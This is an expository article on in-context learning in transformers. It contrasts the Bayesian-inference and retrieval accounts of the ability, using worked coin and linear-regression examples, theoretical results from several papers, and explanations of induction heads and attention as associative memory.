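# In-context learning as Bayesian inference or as retrieval: how transformers adapt from demonstrations

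## In-context learning and the two accounts of it

In-context learning is a trained language model's ability to take up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, trace the term to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. That paper's definition also covers prompts that contain only a written instruction, but most research on how the ability works focuses on prompts made of demonstrations, each an input paired with its output.

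Fine-tuning adapts a trained model by changing its weights, whereas in-context learning changes only the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes a text. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* treats the two as distinct learning algorithms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that most models also lack a long-term memory that they can edit. In-context adaptation is therefore lost once the prompt is gone.

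In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, the model infers which task probably produced the demonstrations and predicts accordingly, as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the retrieval account, it uses something already stored in its weights or present earlier in the prompt. The two accounts conflict only on some questions, but they can seem more opposed than they are, partly because "retrieval" has at least three meanings.

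### A prompt and a puzzle

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this prompt:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, "Marie Curie was" could continue in many ways, such as "a physicist", "born in Warsaw" or "married to Pierre". The two lines above it narrow the options to nationalities, even though the prompt contains no instruction to give one.

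People learn from examples without effort, so it is easy to miss how odd it is that GPT-3 can too. Researchers had trained earlier systems specifically to learn from examples, but they trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of ordinary text. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes in-context learning as mysterious because nobody trained GPT-3 to do it.

The prompt also differs from ordinary text. An encyclopedia biography usually moves from name to nationality to occupation, but here "Mahatma Gandhi" comes right after "German", a jump that rarely occurs in ordinary documents. So the model adapts correctly to a sequence that is improbable given its training. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that a model can infer the task despite such jumps.

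### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

The models at issue here are transformers, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe the computation in a few steps. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

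hidden state after layer *l* = hidden state after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the transformer's vector at one position after one layer. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other positions, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately. For attention, the model computes a query at each position and compares it with a key at every position up to and including that one. The better the match, the larger the share of that position's value vector in the attention output. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out this process in parallel. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into next-token probabilities.

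Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so "Einstein was German" can affect the prediction of "Polish" only through attention. The model computes the match scores afresh for every text, unlike its weights, which stay fixed. This lets the same network treat "Marie Curie was" differently after different opening lines.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference starts from something unknown and a set of possible values for it. In the Bayesian account the unknown is the latent task, the unobserved rule or source that generated the sequence. Miller (2015), in *Lecture Notes on Bayesian Statistics*, sets out the standard vocabulary. The prior is the probability of each possible value before any data. The likelihood is the probability that a given value would produce the data actually observed. The posterior is the probability of each value after the data,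 and Bayes' rule gives it:

p(task | context) = p(context | task) × p(task) ÷ p(context)

Suppose the tasks "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation" have similar priors. The word "German" after "Albert Einstein was" is likely under the nationality task and very unlikely under the occupation task, so a single demonstration moves most of the posterior to nationality. A second demonstration ending in "Indian" moves more of it there.

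A forecaster does not have to settle on one task. The posterior predictive averages the forecasts of all the tasks, each weighted by its posterior:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | task, context) × p(task | context)

Xie and colleagues propose that in-context learning amounts to this sum, though the model need not compute it explicitly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this "amortized" because training finds the inference rule once, which takes a lot of computation, and the model then reuses the rule on every prompt.

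Checking the proposal requires a measure of how far a model's forecast lies from the posterior predictive. The usual choice is the KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) ÷ q(x)]

This is the average extra surprise, in bits, for someone who forecasts with q when the outcomes follow p (natural logarithms give nats instead). It is zero only when p and q are equal. Swapping p and q generally changes the value.

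### Two coins

Suppose that all of a model's training data came from two coins, one landing heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8, and that each coin produced half of the sequences. The ideal predictor for such data has a prior of one half on each coin. It now receives 20 tosses, 12 heads and 8 tails. The likelihood is 0.8¹² × 0.2⁸ under the 0.8 coin and 0.2¹² × 0.8⁸ under the other. Most of this cancels in the ratio, which leaves (0.8 ÷ 0.2)⁴ = 4⁴ = 256. With odds of 256 to 1, the forecast for heads is

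0.8 × 256/257 + 0.2 × 1/257 = 0.798

Another predictor has a prior spread evenly over every possible coin. With that prior, Miller's formula amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts, so the forecast is 13/22 = 0.591. Although both predictors saw the same tosses and applied the same rule, the KL divergence of the second forecast from the first is 0.14 bits.

| Tosses seen | Odds for the 0.8 coin over the 0.2 coin | Forecast, two-coin prior | Forecast, uniform prior | Share of heads so far |
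|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 4 to 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| 12 heads in 20 | 256 to 1 | 0.798 | 0.591 | 0.600 |
| 120 heads in 200 | about 10²⁴ to 1 | 0.800 | 0.599 | 0.600 |

KL divergence also explains the number 256. The tosses came up heads 60% of the time. The divergence of the 0.8 coin from a 0.6 coin is 0.151 bits per toss, and that of the 0.2 coin is 0.551. The difference of 0.4 bits per toss adds up to 8 bits over 20 tosses, and 2⁸ is 256. The posterior therefore favors the coin in the prior that is closest by this measure, even when no coin in the prior fits the tosses well.

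*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) names two kinds of Bayesian predictor. A memorizing predictor has a prior over only the tasks seen in training, while a generalizing predictor has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from.

The memorizing predictor also retrieves, in the ordinary sense: it infers which of its stored coins produced the tosses and applies what it has stored about that coin. It is therefore more useful to ask what its prior covers than whether it infers or retrieves. After one head, the two forecasts differ by only 0.013, a gap that the errors of a slightly imperfect network could easily obscure. A long run from a 0.6 coin is a much better test, because the memorizing predictor stays at 0.8 however many tosses it gets.

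### Three things called retrieval

The coins illustrate task retrieval, in which the model recognises a task it met in training and applies what its weights store about it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this task recognition and defines it strictly as identifying the task from the inputs and labels without using how they are paired. Film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification, since such text is common in training data. In task learning, by contrast, the model uses the pairs to work out a mapping it had not stored.

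Lin and Lee (2024) showed in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* that a Bayesian predictor can produce even this contrast, moving from retrieval to learning while following the same rule. In their model of the training data, the tasks are noisy linear functions that fall into clusters. A few demonstrations mostly change the probability of each cluster, and the predictor behaves as if it were picking a familiar task. With many demonstrations, the estimate within each cluster also shifts from the cluster's centre towards the function that the demonstrations follow.

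"Retrieval" can also mean looking up an earlier item in the prompt. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studies a simple version called associative recall, where the prompt lists pairs of symbols, then repeats one symbol, and the model has to give its partner. The answer is in the prompt, so the model does not need to have stored that pair. Transformers typically solve such tasks with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Rai and colleagues give the example of a surname split into tokens. If a text already contains "Mr D urs ley", the head responds to a second "Mr D" by copying "urs". *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) similarly compares attention to a key-value memory over the context.

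The remaining sense involves a task vector, a direction in the hidden states that encodes the task and can steer the model when an experimenter inserts it. The model compresses the demonstrations into this vector, which then triggers behaviour stored in the weights without further need for the demonstrations. This claim concerns the form in which task information passes through the network, and it is compatible with task retrieval from the weights. Prompt lookup could also supply some of the information in the vector.

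The Curie prompt shows how the three senses differ. Copying from earlier in the prompt could yield "German" or "Indian" but not "Polish", which doesn't appear there, so the fact about Curie has to come from the weights. The demonstrations indicate that nationality is wanted, and a task vector is one way the final position could carry that information.

### Function and mechanism

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis to questions of this kind. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers their physical realisation. The paper puts Bayesian models at the computational level and induction heads at the implementation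 level. The Bayesian account concerns the function a model computes, meaning which prediction it makes for each context, while most retrieval accounts concern the mechanism that computes it.

Two different mechanisms could produce the forecast of 13/22. One would hold a probability for every possible coin, update them all after each toss and then average. The other would count the heads and tails in the prompt, add one to each count and divide by the new total. Counting involves no posterior and consists largely of looking things up in the prompt, but the two mechanisms agree on every sequence, so an experimenter who sees only the outputs cannot tell them apart. Finding the counting procedure inside the network would show how it makes its forecasts, but would not refute the Bayesian account.

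The two accounts fit together even more closely for the memorizing predictor. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) describe task retrieval as the posterior predictive with its prior restricted to the training tasks. They propose that the hidden state represents the posterior as a mixture of task vectors, so that the network looks up each stored task's prediction and weights it by that task's posterior probability. If they are right, the network performs Bayesian inference by retrieving stored tasks.

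There are other proposed mechanisms as well. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, regard the mechanisms as not fully understood. They describe the most prominent theory as the idea that transformers run general learning algorithms as they process a prompt, which differs from both accounts discussed here. Gradient descent, which reduces error step by step, is one candidate algorithm. This theory need not compete with the Bayesian account. Zhou and colleagues summarise work by Akyürek and colleagues on linear regression, in which the predictions of trained transformers approached those of Bayesian estimators as the networks grew wider and deeper.

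### How each account could be wrong

Retrieval can fail in different ways, depending on which sense of the word is meant. If a model can only recall tasks stored in its weights, then demonstrations of an unfamiliar task should push it to the nearest familiar one, and further demonstrations should not help. The Stanford AI Lab post favours the idea that models "locate" stored concepts, but it also describes a case that seems to contradict it: GPT-3 did almost perfectly on an invented task that mapped sports to animals, and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept may be a composition of many parts, so familiar operations such as swapping labels can combine into a new task. This seems plausible, but it makes the claim harder to refute, since with enough recombination few tasks count as unfamiliar.

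If in-context learning relies on lookup in the prompt, disabling the attention heads that perform the lookup should remove the ability. If it relies on a task vector, the model should be able to perform the task on a prompt without demonstrations when given a vector taken from a prompt that has them. Testing either prediction requires experiments on the network's internals.

The Bayesian account is hard to falsify when stated loosely, because some prior would produce almost any single forecast. It becomes testable when the prior is fixed in advance. The claim is then that, across all contexts, the model's next-token probabilities match the posterior predictive of the single prior implied by its training data. In the two-coin model, each head therefore multiplies the odds by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, whatever came before. The order of the tosses cannot matter because they are exchangeable,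 meaning that they have the same joint probability in any order. A model that forecast 0.798 after one arrangement of 12 heads and 8 tails, and 0.6 after another, would not be Bayesian in this sense.

Good scores are much weaker evidence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) makes the general point that good average loss alone does not establish Bayesian behaviour. With the two training coins, for example, long sequences nearly always have a clear majority of heads or tails, so a crude rule that gives heads a probability of 0.8 when heads lead and 0.2 when tails lead would score almost as well as the ideal predictor without tracking any odds. Their predictions would differ noticeably only on short or evenly balanced sequences.

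Large language models pose a further difficulty because nobody knows the exact posterior for natural language. Without it, *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) argues, true Bayesian computation is indistinguishable from learned heuristics or memorized templates. Some of the models' errors look like the effect of a prior, but any system that favours frequent answers would err in the same direction, Bayesian or not. For example, Ku and colleagues recount a finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

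## Why next-token prediction leads to Bayesian inference

If a language model's training text comes from a mixture of latent tasks, the next-token prediction with the lowest expected loss is the posterior predictive, even though training involves no explicit tasks, priors or posteriors.

The loss on each token is −log q(x | c), where c is the context, x is the token that came next and q is the model's forecast. Suppose that each training sequence arose in two steps: a draw of a task from a prior, then a draw of the tokens from that task. Averaged over the tasks that could have produced c, the next token has the distribution p(x | c), which is the posterior predictive. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

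−Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = −Σ p(x | c) log p(x | c) + KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the next token, which does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the posterior predictive is the unique best forecast in every context that occurs in training, and therefore the best overall. *Learning Source Structure* uses the same identity to interpret a model's excess loss as its average KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast.

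The two-coin example shows why averaging over tasks gives better predictions than picking one. After one head, the posterior predictive probability of another head is 0.68. A model that used only the more likely coin would predict 0.8, and its expected loss on the next toss would be 0.058 bits higher.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* points out that this result does not depend on the architecture. It identifies the best forecast regardless of how that forecast is computed, so it holds for a transformer, a recurrent network or an enormous lookup table. For the same reason, it does not show whether a particular network can represent that forecast or whether training will find it. It also does not constrain predictions for contexts that never occur in training, and it barely constrains them for very rare contexts, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss.

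The ideal predictor loses little by not knowing the task. The probability it assigns to a sequence is a sum over tasks, where each term is the task's prior times the probability of the sequence under that task. This sum is at least as large as the true task's term. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total extra loss compared with one that knows the task is therefore at most log(1/prior), where the prior is that of the true task, however long the sequence. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a bound of log(1/prior)/t on the average extra loss over t demonstrations. For a task with a prior of one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9 nats, so the average is at most 0.69 nats per demonstration over ten demonstrations and 0.07 over a hundred.

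### Documents and prompts in the theory of Xie and colleagues

The log-loss argument covers sequences that resemble the training data, but a few-shot prompt like the one about Marie Curie doesn't resemble that data. Xie and colleagues asked whether the ideal predictor for documents would still infer the right task from such a prompt.

In their account of the training data, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process with a set of hidden states. At each step, the process emits a token that depends on its current state, then moves at random to another state. The latent task, θ, fixes the probabilities of those moves. Generating a document means drawing θ from the prior and running the process for the length of the document.

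A prompt for a task θ* contains n complete examples, each k tokens long. The first k − 1 tokens of an example are the input and the last is the output. The hidden Markov model for θ* generates every example, restarting each time from a state drawn from a separate start distribution. A delimiter such as a line break follows each example, and the prompt ends with a test input without its output. Transitions within an example therefore have the same probabilities as in a training document, but transitions across a delimiter may be very improbable.

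Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has fitted the training distribution p exactly. What remains is a question of pure probability: whether p, conditioned on a prompt that p itself would hardly ever generate, ranks the right answer first. To answer it, they compare every rival task θ with the true one through the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) ÷ p(prompt | θ*)]

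Here n counts the completed examples, and the prompt includes the test input. The forecast for the answer y is then

p(y | prompt) ∝ Σ p(y | prompt, θ) × exp(n × r_n(θ)) × p(θ)

with an integral in place of the sum if the tasks form a continuum. For the true task, r_n is zero and the exponential factor is 1. If r_n settles at a negative value for every rival, their factors shrink exponentially and only the true task still counts.

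Under the training distribution, the examples are not independent given a candidate task, because the hidden state at the end of one example influences the start of the next. This dependence makes the limit of r_n harder to find. Xie and colleagues address this by assuming that only certain hidden states emit the delimiter, so when it appears, the process must have just passed through one of them. They can then treat the examples as approximately independent, with a bounded error for each one.

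### When the true task wins

Each token of an example carries some evidence for θ* over a rival. Its expected size is a KL divergence between the two tasks' forecasts for that token, given the tokens before it. The distinguishability condition requires the total over the k tokens to exceed two errors:

KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_k > ε_start + ε_delim

The start error accounts for examples that begin in a state that would be unusual in a document. The delimiter error accounts for other tasks that give the delimiter a higher probability than the true task does.

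Suppose the signal is 0.5 nats per example and the two errors add up to 0.2. The rival loses at least 0.3 nats per example in the long run, so after n examples its weight relative to the true task is about e^(−0.3n), which is 0.05 after 10 examples and 0.0025 after 20. A rival with a prior 100 times as large would still be ahead after 15 examples but fall behind at the 16th. Longer examples help a great deal because the signal accumulates with every token, while the errors arise only once per example. If doubling the length raised the signal to 1 nat, the relative weight after 10 examples would be e^(−8), or 0.0003.

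By Theorem 1, if the condition holds for every rival and some regularity conditions are met, the model's top answer converges to the most probable answer under the prompt's own distribution as n grows, and the error rate reaches its lowest possible value in the limit. The theorem covers only the top answer, not the full set of probabilities, and it gives no guarantee for a fixed number of examples. One of its conditions limits how unusual the starts of the examples can be, and this limit becomes stricter as the gap in probability between the right answer and the runner-up shrinks.

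In this theory, the posterior selects a task that was already in the training mixture, so the model retrieves a task by Bayes' rule and never works out a new one. Every token of the input helps identify the task, as does the way inputs are paired with outputs.

The condition fails when some rival is too similar to the true task. A continuous family of tasks always contains such rivals, but confusing two nearly identical tasks should do little harm. Xie and colleagues turn this into two fallback bounds on the excess error rate in the limit of many examples. One assumes that the tasks' forecasts vary smoothly with θ, and the other drops that assumption but averages over test inputs of random length. Both take the form

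excess error ≤ g⁻¹(constant × error terms ÷ (k − 1))

where g⁻¹ converts excess log loss into excess mistakes. Xie and colleagues describe the result as shrinking roughly as 1/k with example length. The quantity in the brackets does shrink that way, but g(δ) is close to δ²/2 for small δ, so its inverse behaves like a square root. For very long examples, the guarantee therefore improves more like 1/√k.

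### How well the assumptions hold

The most consequential assumption behind these theorems is that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. Zhang and colleagues object that this hides the relationship between pretraining and in-context learning. The assumption is also least secure for few-shot prompts, the case the theorems are meant to explain, because such prompts are so rare in the training distribution. Suppose that each of the nine joins in a ten-example prompt is a thousand times less probable than an ordinary transition. The prompt is then 10²⁷ times rarer than comparable continuous text, and a model could predict anything after it without noticeably affecting its training loss. Real networks do apply what they learn from common contexts to rare ones, but the log-loss argument doesn't explain why.

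The prompt's task must also belong to the family of training tasks. If it does not, the posterior gives it no weight and favours whichever training task fits best, as in the coin example where the forecast stayed at 0.8. Consistent with this, in-context learning failed on unseen tasks in Xie and colleagues' small-scale experiments with their synthetic GINC dataset. They suggest that a model might handle some new tasks by recombining parts, such as applying a familiar operation to unfamiliar content, but their theorems do not cover this.

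The delimiter assumption can be demanding, because delimiters that are more typical of one task than another are evidence about the task, and they may favor the wrong one. Line breaks, for example, are much more common in lists and code than in prose. The assumption's error term contains twice the logarithm of the ratio between an upper bound on a delimiter's probability under any rival task and a lower bound on its probability under the true task. If that ratio were 20, this part of the error would be about 6 nats per example.

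The start error can be large too. It equals log(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability of every hidden state at the start of a sequence. With ten hidden states, c cannot exceed 0.1, so the error is at least 2.3 nats, far more than the total of 0.2 in the example above. At 0.1 nats of signal per token, the examples would need more than 23 tokens to offset it. These are worst-case bounds, so a model may well infer the task even when the condition fails. The theorem is more useful as evidence that in-context learning can work despite the mismatch than as an estimate of how many examples a real prompt needs.

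Zhang and colleagues drop the hidden Markov model. They let the latent task govern a general process that links each input to its output, and show that a perfectly pretrained model still averages its predictions over tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability. Statisticians call this way of computing the posterior predictive Bayesian model averaging. The result is more general partly because it assumes the demonstrations come from the same process as the training data, and so avoids the mismatch that Xie and colleagues had to handle.

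### Retrieval and learning from one posterior

The posterior has an exact formula in Lin and Lee's clustered linear tasks, unlike in hidden Markov models. The model is given pairs of inputs and labels and must predict the label of a new input. Each task has a vector of coefficients w, and the label of an input x is w·x plus noise. The coefficients vary around the centre of the task's cluster, and each cluster has its own typical inputs. Training minimises squared error, so the best prediction is the posterior mean.

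The posterior again consists of clusters, but the demonstrations have changed each cluster's probability and shifted its centre. The prediction uses the average of the shifted centres, weighted by the new probabilities.

A one-dimensional example shows how differently the two changes behave. Suppose two equally probable clusters are centred on slopes of +1 and −1, and every input is 1 or −1 in both clusters. The label noise has variance 1, and the slopes within each cluster have variance 0.01. If the demonstrations follow a slope of exactly 0.3, then after k demonstrations the log odds for the positive cluster are 0.6k/(1 + 0.01k), and that cluster's centre is at (1 + 0.003k)/(1 + 0.01k).

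| Demonstrations | Odds for the positive cluster | Its shifted centre | Predicted slope | Distance from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 234 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| 100 | about 10¹³ to 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | more than 10²³ to 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

After ten demonstrations the predictor has all but chosen a cluster, while that cluster's centre has barely moved. Lin and Lee define this as task retrieval. By a thousand demonstrations the centre has moved most of the way to the true slope, which is task learning. (The near-perfect prediction after one demonstration is luck: the average of the two clusters happens to pass close to 0.3 as the odds change.)

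The table also shows that more demonstrations can temporarily make an ideal predictor worse. Its slope error is 0.30 with no demonstrations and 0.63 with ten. Lin and Lee prove that this "early ascent" occurs when the clusters are tight enough and the best-fitting cluster gives a worse prediction than the one made without demonstrations. The predictor first retrieves the misleading task, and it needs many more demonstrations to correct the error. By the same reasoning, they predict that systematically wrong labels can help at first, by identifying the right cluster, but do harm later, once the predictor starts to fit them.

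GPT-3 showed such a pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues attribute such dips to the unfamiliar structure of the prompt, which lowers accuracy until enough examples offset it. The LAMBADA scores fit both this explanation and Lin and Lee's, but an example from Lin and Lee fits theirs better. They showed GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The model answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the second question, as though it had retrieved question answering rather than translation.

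The exact formulas require strong assumptions: the tasks are linear, the labels in the prompt have no noise, and training on infinite data has produced the optimal predictor. The analysis does not model any particular architecture, so it cannot establish that a language model moves from retrieval to learning for this reason.

### From the ideal predictor to a trained transformer

To connect the theory to transformers, someone has to show that attention can compute a posterior predictive and that training gets close to it. Zhang and colleagues address both steps. For the first, they assume that the value vector of each demonstration is a linear function of features of its key, plus Gaussian noise, and that the unknown linear function is the latent task. Given a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean for a query is

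Vᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ s

where V stacks the value vectors, S contains the similarity of every pair of keys, s contains the similarity of each key to the query and λ allows for noise. Ordinary attention also combines the values according to how well the keys match the query. The difference is the matrix inverse, which discounts demonstrations that duplicate one another. Softmax attention, the standard kind, lacks this correction, so a demonstration that appears five times counts five times.

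Zhang and colleagues prove that the two agree, up to a constant factor, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. The proof assumes independent key-value pairs of unit length and one particular measure of similarity. The result supports the idea that attention suits Bayesian averaging, but few-shot prompts are short, so the limit gives little information about them. The formula also makes inference harder to distinguish from lookup, since the posterior mean here is itself a similarity-weighted combination of values from the prompt.

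In the second step, they bound the average distance between the trained model's predictions and the true conditional probabilities. One part of the bound comes from limits on what the architecture can represent and shrinks as the network gets deeper. The other part comes from limited data and shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. The analysis assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability in every context, and that training finds the weights that best fit the data.

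To extend this bound to prompts, Zhang and colleagues multiply the pretraining error by a factor κ, the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in the training data. The ratio is finite for any prompt that occurs in training, but it can be enormous. For prompts like the one with nine improbable joins, κ could be around 10²⁷, and the bound would guarantee nothing useful. Xie and colleagues handled the mismatch between prompts and training data by assuming that the model fits the training distribution perfectly, but a real model has some error, which κ multiplies.

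Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, measure the distance to the Bayes rule directly. They consider regression tasks from several families, such as linear and curved functions, and split the expected squared error of any predictor exactly:

in-context error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor, and only more demonstrations can reduce it. Squared error splits into these two terms just as cross-entropy splits into KL divergence and entropy. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the Bayes gap as the standard for judging any in-context learner.

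The identity holds for every architecture, but the bound on the gap does not. Wakayama and Suzuki prove it for a transformer with uniform attention, which gives all the demonstrations equal weight. The network encodes each demonstration as m features, averages them and combines the average with the query. Averaging loses nothing essential in this setting, because the demonstrations are exchangeable and the Bayes rule ignores their order. With N training prompts of p demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected gap is at most

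m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

Here d is one more than the number of input dimensions, and α, which is at most 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes rule responds to changes in the prompt. More features allow a finer approximation but require more data. The last term depends only on the number of prompts, so longer prompts cannot make up for too few tasks.

With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink as (pN)^(−2α/(d+2α)). For α = 1 and a single input dimension, a hundred times as much data cuts them by a factor of 10. With eight input dimensions, the factor is only 2.3. Wakayama and Suzuki also trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of two families. A curve based on the product pN explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, whereas curves based on N or p alone explained 3% or less. The trend therefore also holds for ordinary attention, which the proof does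 not cover. The difference between uniform and ordinary attention matters for the retrieval account because induction heads attend by matching tokens, which uniform attention cannot do.

Wakayama and Suzuki's result for the posterior variance resembles Lin and Lee's account but does not require linear tasks. The error due to uncertainty about the task family falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, as long as each demonstration favours the true family on average. The remaining error is no more than the worst-case error of the best method designed for that family. The predictor therefore identifies the kind of problem quickly and uses most of a long prompt to learn the particular function.

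*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a large enough transformer with softmax attention and enough training data can come arbitrarily close to the posterior mean. The test tasks can have a different distribution from the training tasks, and the paper measures the difference by the chi-squared divergence, χ². This shift multiplies the part of the error bound due to imperfect training by √(χ² + 1). A divergence of 99 makes that part ten times as large, which more training can offset. If some test tasks lie outside the range of the training prior, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Like Xie and colleagues, Ma and colleagues need the new task to fall within the prior, but they do not require a perfect fit.

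These bounds still assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, but gradient descent may stop elsewhere. They also describe averages over tasks. If a task makes up a millionth of the training data, an excess loss of 1 nat per token on that task adds only a millionth of a nat to the model's average loss. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for transformers that estimate statistical quantities such as treatment effects. A number of training samples that grows roughly with the square of the prior's complexity is enough for good performance on nearly all tasks drawn from a distribution close to the prior. Guaranteeing good performance on one fixed task, for every model with near-minimal training loss, requires a number that grows exponentially.

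## How attention retrieves

Everything that a transformer takes from its demonstrations reaches the prediction through attention. For a query q, an attention head computes

output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ ÷ √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value at position i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The dot product q·kᵢ grows as the query matches the key better. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights wᵢ that add up to 1.

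Attention returns a weighted average of all the values, whereas an ordinary lookup table returns only the value whose key matches exactly. The scale of the scores determines how close attention comes to an ordinary lookup. If three keys have scaled scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first value gets 98% of the weight. With scores a tenth as large, the weights are 0.44, 0.29 and 0.27, close to a plain average. Training sets the scale of the scores, so the same formula can produce near-exact copying in one head and broad averaging in another.

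### The induction head on five tokens

Suppose a prompt contains the tokens K 7 Q 2 K, and the next token should be 7 because 7 followed the first K. A single head at the final K can find the earlier K, but the value there describes K, not the token after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a solution that uses two heads in different layers. The first head attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token's identity forward.

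| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Matches the query K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | nothing | no |
| 2 | 7 | K | yes |
| 3 | Q | 7 | no |
| 4 | 2 | Q | no |
| 5 | K | 2 | no |

The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, K, while its keys encode the copied tokens in the third column. Only position 2 matches, so the head attends there and raises the probability of 7, the token at that position.

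This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics stored in the weights don't help predict the next token. The model uses a procedure stored in its weights to copy content from the prompt, so this is retrieval in the sense of prompt lookup.

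If the keys and queries encode meaning as well as identity, the same circuit can match tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues propose that this approximate matching accounts for most in-context learning in large models, though their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. They measure in-context learning differently, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a related kind of head that copies whole words and contributes to translation.

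Copying can come close to Bayesian prediction. Suppose K has appeared three times, followed twice by 7 and once by 2. A head that weights the three matches equally and uses those weights directly as its forecast gives 7 a probability of 2/3. If 7 and 2 are the only possible successors and the prior over their probabilities is uniform, the posterior predictive adds one to each count, as in the coin example, and gives 3/5. After 300 appearances in the same proportions, the two forecasts are 0.667 and 0.666. The induction head approximates the ideal predictor for sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and their forecasts differ noticeably only when there are few matches.

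### Attention as an associative memory

A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns and recovers them from incomplete or noisy versions. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, introduced a version with continuous values. It starts from a state ξ and repeatedly applies the update

new ξ = Σ pᵢ xᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the stored patterns. One update is one step of softmax attention, with the state as the query, the patterns as both keys and values, and β in place of 1/√d.

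The network also has an energy, a number that the updates never increase:

E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½‖ξ‖² + constant

Each update lowers the energy until the state settles at an attractor, a point that further updates leave unchanged. A pattern that differs enough from the others has an attractor very close to it, and one update usually brings the state almost to that attractor. The remaining error shrinks exponentially as the patterns become better separated. Patterns that resemble one another share an attractor near their average. When no pattern stands out, the state settles near the average of them all. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the patterns, while heads in higher layers average over subsets.

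They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, whereas the classical network stores about 0.14 patterns per dimension if small errors are allowed. However, the guarantee is weak for small networks. In one of their worked settings, with 20 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001, it covers only about seven patterns.

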